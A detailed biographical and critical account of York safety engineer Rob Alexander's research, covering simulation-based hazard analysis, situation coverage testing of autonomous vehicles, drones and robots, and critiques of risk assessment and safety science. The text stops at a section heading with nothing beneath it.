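# Rob Alexander, University of York safety engineer: career and work on autonomous systems

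## Career at the University of York and doctoral work

Rob Alexander is a computer scientist, safety engineer and senior lecturer at the University of York in England. He studies the safety of machines that act without close human direction, such as driverless cars and drones. His staff page, the University of York's *Rob Alexander*, lists his interests as analysing and testing the safety of robots and of groups of interacting programs, using simulation to find hazards, and checking by experiment and observation whether safety engineers' methods work. Ideas from this work include situation coverage, which is the share of a defined set of external situations in which a robot has been tested. Another is probative blindness, a term from his papers with Andrew Rae for safety activity that gives people confidence but could not have shown them that the system was unsafe.

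Alexander, the hospital doctor Ruth Alexander-Bown and the York safety researcher Tim Kelly explained the basics of safety engineering to outsiders in the *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*. Safety engineers start from the hazard, a state of a system that may lead to an accident. Their example is loss of steering control in a car. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, done before accidents happen. The three tried a small analysis on a proposed medical product, artificial platelets that would speed up the clotting of wounds, and listed eight accidents and seven hazards by brainstorming. One hazard was contamination with bacteria. A designer who learns of it late may already have chosen to store the platelets at body temperature, at which bacteria grow well.

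A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. In the simplest case, the developer argues that the hazard analysis found every hazard, that the design deals with each of them, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a chemical plant, part of the argument might be that a pressure relief valve will jam shut no more than once in 10,000 operating hours, with evidence for that figure. The argument is informal and well short of proof. A regulator or independent assessor reads it and decides whether the system may operate.

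An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without close human direction, such as a survey drone that flies its own search pattern. A system of systems is a set of separately built and operated systems that work together. The usual example is air traffic control, where the aircraft, radar stations and control centres have many different owners.

### Degrees and posts

Alexander received a BSc in computer science from Keele University in 2001 and has worked at the University of York since October 2002. *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, which York submitted to the UK's national research assessment, REF2021, gives the October 2002 date. Alexander's own publication list dates his PhD thesis, *Using Simulation for Systems of Systems Hazard Analysis*, to September 2007. The staff page gives 2008 for the PhD, probably because degrees are usually awarded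 some time after the thesis.

York's REF document, which covers research up to 2020, lists Alexander as a Lecturer. When he wrote *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) for a York research centre in May 2026, the university introduced him as a Senior Lecturer, a grade his own page equates with associate professor. York's public pages on him don't date his appointment as lecturer or his promotion, but the promotion most likely came between the REF document and the 2026 article.

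He belongs to the High Integrity Systems Engineering (HISE) research group, which has worked on safety-critical software for more than thirty years and has taught a master's course in the subject since 1995. The group's current page, the University of York's *High Integrity Systems Research Group*, lists Alexander among the academic staff and John McDermid as group lead. The page drops "Engineering" from the group's name, but a job advertisement of 30 June 2026, the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026), still invited applicants to join HISE.

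### Learning how accidents happen from simulations

Alexander published the core of his doctoral method a year before his thesis, in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006). It was the opening paper in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, which Janusz Górski edited for that year's SAFECOMP conference in Gdansk. Dimitar Kazakov, like Kelly, was in York's computer science department.

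Most established safety analysis techniques consider one failure at a time. An engineer lists the components of a vehicle or chemical plant, supposes that one of them fails, and traces the effect to see whether it ends in a hazard. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly argued that this may be inadequate for a system of systems. Its membership changes whenever an aircraft enters the airspace or a military unit receives new equipment, its members form groups as they operate, and wrong information can travel by routes that nobody planned. They also drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly coupled systems can fail catastrophically through several minor faults at once. They added that two members could each do something that is safe in itself but dangerous in combination.

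Their method has five steps. The analyst first builds a multi-agent simulation, a program in which each aircraft, gun or radar station is an "agent" with physical abilities, such as flying speed, and rules of behaviour. The model has to include how agents communicate and the procedures they follow, because the simulation cannot show failures in mechanisms it leaves out. Next the analyst lists deviations. For each channel through which agents affect one another, such as a radio link or shared airspace, the analyst uses seven guide words to consider what might fail: omission, commission (an interaction that nobody expected), early, late, too much, too little and conflicting. The words come from two older hazard analysis techniques, HAZOP and SHARD.

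In the third step, a computer runs the simulation with different combinations of deviations switched on. Each added deviation doubles the number of combinations, so the analysts start with small sets. They put these first because many failures are very unlikely to happen at once. A machine learning program then searches the results for rules that link combinations of deviations to particular accidents. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in "safe" or "accident", because people can read them, unlike neural networks. Finally, the analysts check each rule against the recorded runs to see whether it reflects the real system or only a quirk of the simulation, and decide whether the design should change.

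They tried this on an imaginary military unit in an anti-guerrilla operation. Drones flew fixed search paths and reported enemy positions to a picture that the whole unit shared, unmanned guns fired on those positions, and helicopters with infantry on board then flew in to take the ground. The model had 18 possible failures, each belonging to one vehicle, which makes about 260,000 combinations. The three ran them all and studied the results by hand, so as to have a known answer to compare with. They found three hazards:

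- friendly forces in the field of fire of inaccurate artillery
- a drone in shared airspace with no ability to detect other aircraft
- a helicopter moving into range of a strong enemy unit

The learning program received only the first 8,000 runs, since nobody could run every combination in a model of realistic size. It produced trees for eight specific accidents, which together covered all three hazards, as the team had predicted. Some trees were trivial. In one, drone 1 collided with drone 4 if and only if drone 4's air sensors had failed.

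The tree for an accident in which a gun hit helicopter 1 was odder. The accident happened in only 14 runs, and only when drone 4 had lost its communications, drone 2 had kept them, and gun 3 could hit the square it aimed at. Watching the runs showed that without drone 4's reports, the unit detected enemy positions in a different order, which changed the order in which the guns chose targets and the helicopters flew out. If drone 2 fell silent too, the order changed again and the helicopter was safe. A second failure could therefore prevent an accident that one failure alone would cause, which would be hard to foresee from a list of components. Drone 4's path covered many of the enemy positions, so the team suggested sharing the search more evenly, perhaps with an extra drone.

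The trees for helicopters under enemy fire were much bigger, with 42 to 56 rules each. To shrink them, the team gave every failure a probability of one in a thousand and dropped any rule with a combined probability below 10⁻¹¹, a threshold taken from the nuclear industry. This kept only rules that need three or fewer simultaneous failures, leaving 14 to 21 per helicopter. The team called the calculation somewhat naive because it treats failures as independent, when many failures in a system of systems have a common cause.

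The trees' reported accuracy, between 96.7% and 100%, is less impressive than it looks. Only 192 of the 8,000 runs ended with no accident at all, and for each tree the team discarded the runs that contained only other accidents. A rule that always predicted an accident would therefore have scored about 97% on the enemy-fire cases, and the tree for helicopter 1 scored 96.7%. The figures also come from the runs that the program learned from. This would be a serious defect in a forecasting tool, but it matters less here because the trees were meant for analysts to read.

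A bigger limitation is that the team already knew the hazards when it judged whether the rules covered them. It therefore could not be sure whether an engineer who started from the rules alone would have discovered the hazards or only noted that accidents could happen. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly thought it plausible that the engineer would have discovered them, but said that a firmer answer would need larger, industrial case studies.

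The thesis followed in 2007. Alexander and his York colleague Kester Clegg then applied its idea of varying a simulation to expose hazards to civil air traffic control, in a project named ASHiCS with the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and Thales Netherlands. According to the University of York's summary, ASHiCS used a search algorithm to reconfigure air traffic simulations and find hazardous situations automatically. In January 2013, Alexander and Kelly published a journal article on the subject of the thesis, *Supporting systems of systems hazard analysis using multi-agent simulation*, in *Safety Science*.

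### Doubts about "system of systems"

By then Alexander had questioned the concept on which his thesis rested. In *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, Rae and Alexander (2011) began by observing that safety analysis is practical work in which even "hazard" has no agreed definition. On this view, a new category or method is justified only if it is useful. Other researchers had already objected that all safety analysis should consider people and organisations, and that so-called systems of systems do not benefit from separate methods.

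Rae and Alexander accepted part of this. They identified a range of circumstances in which existing techniques, including those designed for organisations as well as machines, are unreliable at finding certain types of hazard. Those circumstances cover only some of what people usually call a system of systems. They judged that using new techniques across the whole category, without knowing where they work best, would be counterproductive, and recommended investing cautiously and measuring the costs and benefits.

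This narrows the case for the doctoral method but does not refute it. Simulation might still be justified where the older techniques fail, but calling something a "system of systems" is not enough reason to use it, and the 2006 case study had not compared the method's costs or benefits with those of an established technique. Alexander had not given up the term, and at the same conference in August 2011 he presented a paper with George Despotou and Kelly titled *The Need for SoS Safety Cases*.

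### Collaborators

Alexander has written more papers with Tim Kelly than with anyone else. Kelly worked at York from January 1998 to June 2019 and became a professor there. The joint papers on Alexander's list date from 2004, when they wrote about how systems of systems fail, to 2017. From 2007 to 2010 they worked with Martin Hall-May and others on how to certify autonomous systems under UK military safety standards and how to structure a safety case for one, which was close to the subject of Alexander's thesis. Kelly specialised in safety cases and drafted the guidance on them in ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics and software in cars.

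John McDermid has been at York since March 1987 and was lead author of the UK's Defence Standard 00-056 on safety. Between 2014 and 2016, Alexander, McDermid and Xueyi Zou used simulation and automated search to test the software that keeps drones from colliding. McDermid also wrote papers with Alexander and Rae on whether people should trust numerical estimates of risk as much as they do.

In 2011, Alexander wrote a paper with Clegg, Kelly and Richard Hawkins, a specialist in safety arguments for software, in which they tried out a catalogue of reusable argument patterns in two case studies. York's REF document cites this paper for the "4+1" principles of software safety. Four of the principles concern the software and how it is developed, and the last concerns confidence that developers have met the other four. York credits the principles as the basis of Defence Standards 00-056 and 00-055.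 This is York's own assessment, in a document written to show the university's influence, and it credits the group more than any one author. Hawkins, Kelly and Alexander also applied the idea of the safety case to computer security, in a 2011 report for CESG, then the British government's information security authority, and in a 2017 conference paper. Heather Hawkins, who wrote the 2015 report on situation coverage with Alexander and Rae, is a different person from Richard Hawkins.

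Alexander began publishing with Andrew Rae, who also publishes as Drew Rae and later moved to Griffith University in Australia, in 2010. In their first joint papers, they and Mark Nicholson of York examined how researchers evaluate safety methods and how they should evaluate them. The 2011 critique applied the same questions to Alexander's own subject, and their later papers applied them to the safety profession as a whole.

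### The Assuring Autonomy International Programme

Alexander, Kelly, McDermid and Hawkins were all on the team of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), York's largest effort on the safety of autonomous systems. Kelly wrote in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* that the five-year contract started in January 2018. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research, gave £10 million, and York added about £2 million for management and leadership. The programme was a response to a review the Foundation published in October 2016, which found gaps in the assurance and regulation of robots.

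Other organisations were to do a significant part of the work through "demonstrator" projects on real prototypes or deployments. The first five concerned care robots, construction machinery, factory robots, medication management in an intensive care unit in Derby, and road vehicles in Japan. York's researchers supported these projects and collected the lessons in a public body of knowledge. They also worked on problems that the older methods had not solved, such as how to keep a safety case valid for a machine that continues to learn after it enters service.

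The University of Sheffield's undated profile *Dr Rob Alexander* lists him as a member of the programme's technical management team and chair of the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group, a professional body's committee that writes guidance for industry. His research projects at the time included work on robot testing with situation coverage and on good practice in developing robots for infrastructure maintenance.

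The programme outlasted its first contract, and York's group page describes it as a six-year programme. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, builds on the AAIP's work from within the Department of Computer Science, according to the University of York's job advertisement *Research & Innovation Associate/Fellow in Safe Autonomous Systems*. The changeover seems to have happened in the first half of 2024, since entries on the Centre's *Blog* still referred to AAIP fellows that January but to the Centre by July. McDermid became the Centre's director and still held the post in September 2026, according to its *News and events*. Alexander wrote his article on generative AI for the Centre.

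## Simulation experiments on testing autonomous robots

After his doctorate, Alexander kept using simulation to look for dangerous situations, now mostly to test the control software of particular robots, cars and drones. In *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, Arnold and Alexander (2013) borrowed a technique that film and video game companies use to build landscapes automatically. Their program created varied test situations for a simulated robot and rated how important each run was to safety.

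Randomly generating test situations can take a long time to produce a dangerous one. Alexander, McDermid and Xueyi Zou, then a doctoral student at York, tried evolutionary search instead. The computer simulates a batch of situations, keeps the most promising, recombines and alters them to make the next batch, and repeats. *Safety validation of sense and avoid algorithms using simulation and evolutionary search* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) applied this method to the software a drone uses to detect and avoid other aircraft.

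Their clearest result came two years later, when Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution*, tested ORCA-3D, a widely cited open-source method by which several drones adjust their courses to stay apart. They counted an incident whenever another drone came within 20 metres of the main drone both horizontally and vertically. Five random trials, each of 100,000 encounters between 2 and 11 drones, produced no incidents. They then ran five evolutionary searches of 100,000 encounters each, which favoured encounters that involved few drones and brought them close together, because simple encounters are more likely in real life. Three found incidents. The simplest incident involved four drones. The main drone descended to avoid two flying above it and met another climbing from below.

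Judging by the random trials alone, ORCA-3D had seemed able to handle more than 11 drones. A search like this can find faults, but Zou and his co-authors pointed out that it gives no statistical confidence that faults are absent. Random testing can give that confidence if the encounters match real traffic. In another 2016 paper, *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid proposed a similar search for ACAS XU, a collision avoidance system for drones whose rules a computer generates from a probabilistic model. The source code was not public, so they wrote their own version from technical reports.

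### Situation coverage

Evolutionary search needs a danger score to guide it. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed measuring how varied the tests are instead. In one of their imagined examples, a courier robot leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, expecting to stop on the grass. Nobody has prepared the robot for snow on the grass, and the robot slides towards a crowd of children.

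Software testers often measure coverage by the code, for example by whether the tests have run every line. If the robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, a tester can try all three and never learn that it doesn't account for snow, because there is no snow code to run. Testing against the written requirements fails in the same way if nobody wrote a requirement for snow. Such tests mainly check that the robot matches its specification, which may be wrong. Scripted scenarios could include snow, but testers will probably write only a small set, each with a fixed sequence of events, and a robot's most interesting behaviour often begins after something has made it deviate from the expected course.

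To measure situation coverage, analysts list what the robot might meet, such as types of terrain, weather and other road users. They divide these into classes and count how many classes, or combinations of classes, the tests have included. The measure covers only the situations that analysts think to list, but Alexander and colleagues argued that making the list may itself bring more cases to mind. They also thought that analysts who define a whole space of situations are less likely to repeat the developers' wrong assumptions than testers who write each test directly. An automated search can also use the measure as its goal.

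The worked example is a driverless car in a simulated town. If roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east or west, there are 15 possible junction shapes, counting dead ends (2⁴ − 1). The car may also meet four types of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians. Testers have 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover if each shape and each type of road user must appear at least once, or 15 × 4 = 60 combinations if the car must meet every type of road user at every shape.

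The larger set might expose a car that doesn't allow for the length of a lorry, and so might start its own turn while the lorry is still clearing the junction and swinging its back wheels out. But the boxes don't specify the direction from which each vehicle arrives, or its speed, so a tester could tick all 60 without running the dangerous case.

This is a problem for any coverage measure, because drawing the boxes means assuming that the system behaves, or at least fails, in the same way in every situation within a box. Software testers call this the uniformity hypothesis. One test per box is enough only if the hypothesis is close to true. Alexander and colleagues therefore held that a coverage measure is worth little without a theory to justify its boxes. Such a theory might come from past accidents or from a general model of how robots work.

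They also warned against relying on situation coverage alone, especially when a computer generates the tests. The computer might cover every situation with tests that are otherwise very easy for the robot. They thought situation coverage might be most valuable as a check on tests that engineers had designed by other means. Even so, they expected coverage-guided testing to be a cost-effective way to find faults and predicted that experiments would confirm this. They proposed checking with seeded faults, which researchers put into software on purpose to see whether a test method finds them.

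### The 2019 experiment

Hawkins and Alexander carried out such a check in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019). Their car had to find a target on a small network of roads, T-junctions and dead ends. It also had to avoid hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road, or crossing the centre line without good reason. Hawkins and Alexander wrote 20 faults into its software and used seven of them. One halved the distance at which the car looked for road markings, and another made it look for obstacles only straight ahead while overtaking.

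Hawkins and Alexander defined situations by three distances: from the car's starting point to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. Each distance had six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. The coverage-guided program generated 20,000 candidate maps at random. If a map fell into an empty cell, the program simulated it seven times, once with each fault; otherwise it discarded the map. They repeated the process five times. Each time, they gave the same computing time to a random generator that simulated every map it made, an average of 218 maps per repetition.

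| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 216 | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
| Seeded faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

The guided tests covered more than twice as much of the situation space, yet both methods found every fault. The guided method's small advantage in faults per map came largely from two faults that matter only during overtaking, which it found in 16 percentage points more of its runs. For the other five faults, the difference was 3 to 6 points. Hawkins and Alexander thought this was probably because the guided maps tended to have longer journeys, on which the car was more likely to overtake something. If so, a tester could get much of the benefit by asking for longer journeys.

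They also ran the guided method at different levels of effort, from 200 to 2,500 candidate maps, and compared the coverage with the percentage of runs that found a fault. The correlation was weak, with coverage accounting for only about 17% of the variation in that percentage (r² = 0.17).

Hawkins and Alexander said they had hoped for better results, and mainly blamed the car and the seeded faults. The car's software was immature, and about a third of runs ended in at least one accident even with no seeded fault. The experiment counted a fault as found if the faulty code ran and an accident happened in the same run, whatever had caused the accident. With seven runs per map, accidents unrelated to the faults could alone have produced about two apparent finds per map. To make real finds stand out from these accidents, the pair had chosen faults that were easy to trigger. Random testing was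 already finding all of them, so coverage could hardly improve on it.

The cells may also have been poorly chosen. Hawkins and Alexander had picked the three distances mostly because they were easy to define and program, and admitted that many different maps could produce the same values. Two maps in one cell might therefore differ as much as two maps in different cells, which makes the uniformity hypothesis hard to believe here. The experiment is poor evidence against situation coverage with better-chosen classes, but it shows that a high coverage figure can mean very little. They concluded that the method probably had no significant benefit for simple research software but would likely be valuable for more complex and mature systems, which they had not tested.

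### Robot arms and road junctions

Alexander's next experiment applied the idea to a factory robot. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) simulated a robot arm that moves between a workbench and a spot welder. In the real installation they modelled, a cage keeps people away from the arm. They removed the cage and relied on a sensor that stops the arm when somebody enters its area. A safety analysis identified three hazards, such as a collision, and two unsafe actions, such as the arm moving while something is in its way. The simulation then measured how close each run came to these events.

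The pair compared random generation with five guided searches, using 1,000 runs for each method. All six methods produced every hazard and unsafe action on the list, and their coverage of pairs of conditions differed by less than one percentage point. As in 2019, the test system had accidents so often that guided search offered little advantage over random generation.

The runs were still useful to the safety analysts. Lesage and Alexander had assumed that hazards would occur only after one of the unsafe actions, but they found many cases where a hazard occurred without one. In some, the operator collided with a stationary arm, which the analysis had missed because it did not treat the operator's movement as an action to control. When they sorted the runs by type and looked at examples, they also found that the arm could reach outside its area and hit someone there.

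In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) returned to driverless cars with CARLA, a more realistic simulator that can generate dashboard-camera images. Their car approached a T-junction at the same time as another vehicle, in one of 12 combinations of routes. Rain, fog, road friction and five other conditions each had six levels. A neural network searched the camera images for the other vehicle, and the car braked if the vehicle seemed too close. The test program, SitCov, counted how often it had used each option and was more likely to select those it had used less.

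With no seeded fault, the car crashed in 30 of 100 runs under both SitCov and random generation. Tahir and Alexander then added three faults in turn and counted the extra crashes:

| Seeded fault | Extra crashes, random | Extra crashes, SitCov |
|---|---|---|
| The car ignores a vehicle unless it is 95% sure of it | 39 | 28 |
| The car ignores a vehicle unless it is near the centre of the picture | 24 | 21 |
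| The car brakes only when a vehicle is extremely close | 10 | 7 |

They described the two methods as roughly equal at revealing faults. Random generation was ahead on all three, although even the largest gap, 11 crashes in 100 runs, could be chance. They claimed that SitCov gives a more reliable picture of where the car fails. Random generation tests some junction situations only a few times, so a 100% failure rate for one of them may mean little, while SitCov spreads its runs more evenly. The argument is reasonable, but 100 runs over 12 situations still gives only about eight runs each.

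One explanation from 2019, that the seeded faults had been too easy to find, remained open. Proma and Alexander (2023) tested it in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* by repeating the CARLA experiment with milder versions of the same three faults. For example, the normal car accepted a detection at 70% confidence. Tahir had raised this threshold to 95%, and they raised it to 80%. They expected situation coverage to do better this time, but random generation again did better overall. They concluded that this form of situation coverage, at least, had no advantage over random generation.

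That counts against the easy-faults explanation, but the experiment was still noisy. With the milder braking fault, SitCov recorded 27 crashes, fewer than with no fault. Proma and Alexander attributed this to the car's simple software and single camera. No experiment in this series had yet tested the method on a mature system that rarely crashes without an inserted fault, which was Hawkins and Alexander's condition for a fair test.

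Proma and Alexander also criticised the factory study, which Alexander had co-authored. Its searches had followed a score for safety problems rather than coverage itself. They thought this would make it hard to argue in a safety case that the tests had been thorough. They thought the same was probably true of any method that steers towards the worst failures. The same objection would apply to Zou's evolutionary searches.

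### Drones in mines

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, moved to a drone that surveys an underground mine, in a simulation built from laser scans of a replica mine. They described each situation by five yes-or-no questions:

- whether the drone has to turn a corner
- whether there is an obstacle in its path
- whether any point on its route is near a wall
- whether the mine is completely dark
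- whether a person is present

This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. The drone had to avoid all collisions and slow down when it detected a person nearby.

The team derived the seeded faults from the guide words of HAZOP, a hazard analysis technique that Alexander had also drawn on in his doctoral work. "Late" became a three-second delay in detecting a person, and the drone failed to slow down. "Unintended" became a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and the drone flew into a wall. "More" became a looser test of whether the drone had reached its next point, and it went off course and crashed. All three faults led to breaches of the safety requirements. The simulation also exposed a weakness that nobody had seeded, when the drone turned a corner in total darkness and then hit a bar.

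Proma and colleagues took this as a sign that the approach works for small faults. However, they had no random baseline, and SCALOFT itself picks situations at random and then records which of the 32 it has covered. The study shows that the simulation and its safety monitor can reveal faults, but not that tracking coverage helped find them.

In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) then compared two ways of choosing tests for the mine drone. The comparison used mutation testing, in which a researcher makes small changes to a program and counts how many of the altered versions, or mutants, the tests catch. Alexander is not an author of this paper, but he co-wrote an earlier 2026 paper on its method of scoring risk. That method uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no. Its rules come from expert knowledge, for example that a dark, narrow tunnel is more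 dangerous than a wide, well-lit one. The method gives each situation a risk score, and Proma ran the guided tests only in situations that scored above 0.7.

Each method was run ten times on each of five mutants. The risk-guided tests caught the mutant in 48 of 50 runs (96%), compared with 12 of 50 (24%) for random tests. The guided tests caught the mutant that combined two types of fault in all ten runs, while the random tests never caught it. Proma's explanation is that many random tests take place in wide, bright tunnels, where the faulty code makes no difference to the flight.

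The gap is much larger than in any of the coverage experiments, even with so few mutants, but some of it may not be due to the mutants. The drone in the 2025 study crashed in the dark with no seeded fault, and Proma gives no figure for how often the unaltered drone fails in the high-risk situations. If it often fails, some of the 48 catches would be ordinary crashes, like the background accidents of 2019.

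If the result holds, it supports aiming tests at risky situations, as Zou did with drone encounters ten years earlier. It does not show that coverage helps, because neither set of tests was chosen to fill as many boxes as possible. The guided tests left out every situation with a score of 0.7 or below, so they found more faults but did not cover most ordinary conditions. To learn whether coverage adds anything, Proma would need to compare tests spread evenly across the high-risk situations with a random selection from the same situations.

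In 2015, Alexander and colleagues had considered whether testers should simply search for difficult situations. They argued that testers do not always know which situations will be difficult for a robot, and that anyone who knew this perfectly would already nearly know where all the faults were. Risk rules written by experts have the same weakness, because they would not direct tests towards a danger the experts had overlooked.

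## Studies of how safety engineering is practised

Most safety work is harder to judge than a test method, which a researcher can assess by counting the faults it finds. Engineers hold hazard meetings, calculate risks and write safety cases to prevent accidents that would be rare anyway, so a clean record is weak evidence that the work helped. Researchers also can't build the same railway with and without the safety work to compare the results.

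Alexander, Rae and Mark Nicholson addressed this problem in two papers for a system safety conference in October 2010, *The State of Practice in System Safety Research Evaluation* and *Matching Research Goals and Methods in System Safety Engineering*. Their work suggested that researchers had rarely tested whether safety techniques were fit for purpose. Rae and Alexander later looked for evidence on one widely used technique.

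### Putting a number on risk

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how likely a system is to cause harm, for example that a reactor will leak once in a million years of operation. Regulators and companies use these estimates to choose between designs or decide whether a plant is safe enough. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) searched for evidence on three claims that users of the method make or imply. They rejected the strongest claim, that the final number is accurate enough to base decisions on. They found the second claim, that putting numbers on risk improves safety more than similar analysis without numbers, plausible but untested. They accepted the weakest claim, that the exercise does some good, but thought it a poor defence of something so slow and expensive.

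An estimate is useful as a prediction only if its error is smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. For example, if an aircraft system must have less than one dangerous fault per million flight hours and analysts estimate 0.8, an error of 0.2 is enough to pass an unsafe system. Operating experience seldom reveals such errors. If analysts predict that a plant will have one accident in a million years and the true rate is a hundred times higher, the plant still has a 99.6% chance of running for forty years without an accident.

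Rae and colleagues could not check accuracy directly, so they looked at whether different people who apply a method to the same plant get similar answers, since a method cannot be accurate if their answers are very different. The paper's strongest evidence comes from European benchmark exercises in which several teams used the same data on a chemical installation to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by as much as a million. Part of the spread may come from the teams choosing their own methods, but a regulator usually sees only one team's answer and cannot know where in the spread it lies.

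The three believed that a good risk assessment probably helps people design safer systems, and they built a "maturity model" for telling good assessments from bad ones. It sorts 78 flaws into four levels, with an unreachable ideal above them. To qualify for a level, an assessment must have none of the flaws in the levels below it.

| Level | Meaning | Examples of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | Readers cannot reconstruct what the analysts did | No description of the methods or the system's boundary |
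| Two: invalid | Errors in the analysis swamp the uncertainty it was meant to measure | Ignoring software, human error or natural disasters |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | Treating linked failures as independent |
| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree, because the science is unsettled | Disputed choice or extrapolation of data |
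| Ω: ideal | No criticism or new finding could upset the result | None |

The team drew some of the flaws from their own experience as reviewers. The most extreme estimate they had seen was a 10⁻⁷² chance that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which would give that figure if each bolt had a one-in-a-million chance of failing. But one bad batch of steel could weaken all the bolts.

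The bolts case also casts doubt on the ranking. A false assumption of independence is a Level Three flaw, which is supposed to distort a result without dominating it, but here it made the result meaningless. The model still classes the obviously unrealistic result as a Level Two flaw.

To see whether people make these errors, the team compared the list with nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, on subjects from the space shuttle to gluten in food. All but two of the errors appeared in at least one review, and the team had met the other two in its own work. Nine reviews are too few to show how common each error is. The team called the model a hypothesis and did not test whether organisations that use it produce better assessments.

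### Probative blindness and expert judgement

A risk assessment can be badly wrong and still reassure its readers. Rae and Alexander (2017) called this unwarranted assurance "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. They first presented the idea in a 2014 conference paper with McDermid and Nicholson, subtitled "How Safety Activity can Fail to Update Beliefs about Safety".

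The subtitle suggests distinguishing a blind activity from an informative one by asking whether the result would probably have been different if the system were unsafe. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a design is safe and sends it to a review that passes 95% of safe designs. If the review also passes 95% of unsafe designs, a pass should leave the engineer at 90%. If it passes only 10% of unsafe designs, a pass should raise that to almost 99%, even though the certificate is the same in both cases. An activity may also be useful without being informative in this sense. For instance, training might make operators more careful but reveal nothing about whether the plant is safe.

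Rae and Alexander identified historical instances of probative blindness and discussed their characteristics and causes. Studying past cases can establish that false assurance happens and suggest why, but not how often, because researchers tend to study cases in which something has already gone wrong, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Rae and Alexander intended their description to help researchers investigate current safety activities, where they could ask in advance what result would change anyone's mind.

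One of the checks on the 2014 maturity model could not have failed. The team claimed that the list of flaws was complete with respect to its sources, but whenever it found a new flaw in a source, it added the flaw to the list. By contrast, Alexander's comparisons of situation coverage with random testing produced results that went against his own method.

When data are missing, safety analysts often ask experts how likely an event is. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed evidence from several disciplines on whether these judgements deserve the trust people place in them. They concluded that expert opinion plausibly deserves special standing only where it concerns a well understood, local causal mechanism. An engineer's view of how a familiar valve sticks might qualify, but their estimate of the chance of a disaster at the whole plant probably would not. Good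 questioning methods improve experts' judgements, and so does combining several experts' answers. But Rae and Alexander found no evidence that fuzzy algorithms, neural networks or other complicated ways of processing the answers work better than simple ones.

In Alexander's later work on the mine drone, the experts' rules behind the fuzzy risk scores mostly concern local matters, so they may meet the first condition. The second finding suggests comparing those scores with something simpler, such as a count of the dangerous features in each situation.

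### Reality-based safety science

By 2020 the criticism had widened from particular techniques to the whole field. Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and Alexander argued in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) that safety research had stagnated. In their account, researchers borrow an idea from another field, industry adopts it before anyone has tested it, and more researchers then develop it further without finding out whether it works.

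They took their standard of progress from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A research programme, meaning a developing series of theories, makes progress if its new theories predict things nobody else expects and some of the predictions come true. Newtonian physics progressed when it led astronomers to new planets, and stalled when it could not explain Mercury's orbit. By this standard, the four called safety science a "degenerate" programme.

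One of their examples was STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson introduced in 2004. Many researchers had applied it, but the theory had hardly changed, and nobody had found a case in which it and a rival model made different, testable predictions. Another was the safety case, which had received twenty years of academic elaboration and almost no evaluation. The four committed themselves, and invited others, to:

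- study work, including the work of safety staff, rather than accidents
- describe current work before prescribing changes to it
- investigate and theorise before measuring
- observe directly the practices they investigate
- place each study in a parent discipline, such as psychology, and meet its standards
- prefer real-world case studies to worked examples when studying safety methods
- treat practitioners as respected partners

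The four defended the first commitment by arguing that accidents are rare, that researchers know them almost entirely through other people's investigations, and that each one has too many possible explanations to test a theory. Work happens every day, and anyone with access can watch it. The same reasoning counts against relying heavily on the historical cases in the paper on probative blindness.

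The sixth depends on a strict definition of a case study, in which researchers watch something that would have happened without them and try to limit their own influence. In a worked example, researchers apply a method themselves to a problem that suits it. This can show that the method can find a known hazard, but not how it performs when busy engineers use it. By this definition, the military study in Alexander's doctoral work was a worked example, and so was the 2019 car experiment, which he and Heather Hawkins had subtitled "an Initial Case Study". The manifesto is written in the first person, and Alexander and his co-authors counted themselves as part of the problem.

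The manifesto is an argument rather than a survey of the field. It cites systematic reviews that found few good evaluations of safety measures, but Rae and colleagues picked the main examples themselves. Their remedy also only partly resolves the original difficulty. Observers can find out whether a manager's behaviour changes what workers know or do, but Rae and colleagues conceded that researchers probably cannot directly evaluate whether it makes anyone safer.

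Alexander followed the manifesto in 2023 with a York report, *Exemplar Papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering*, according to the research repository White Rose Research Online. Judging by its title, the report supplements the manifesto's principles with model papers and focuses on engineering.

### Practice as desired, required and observed

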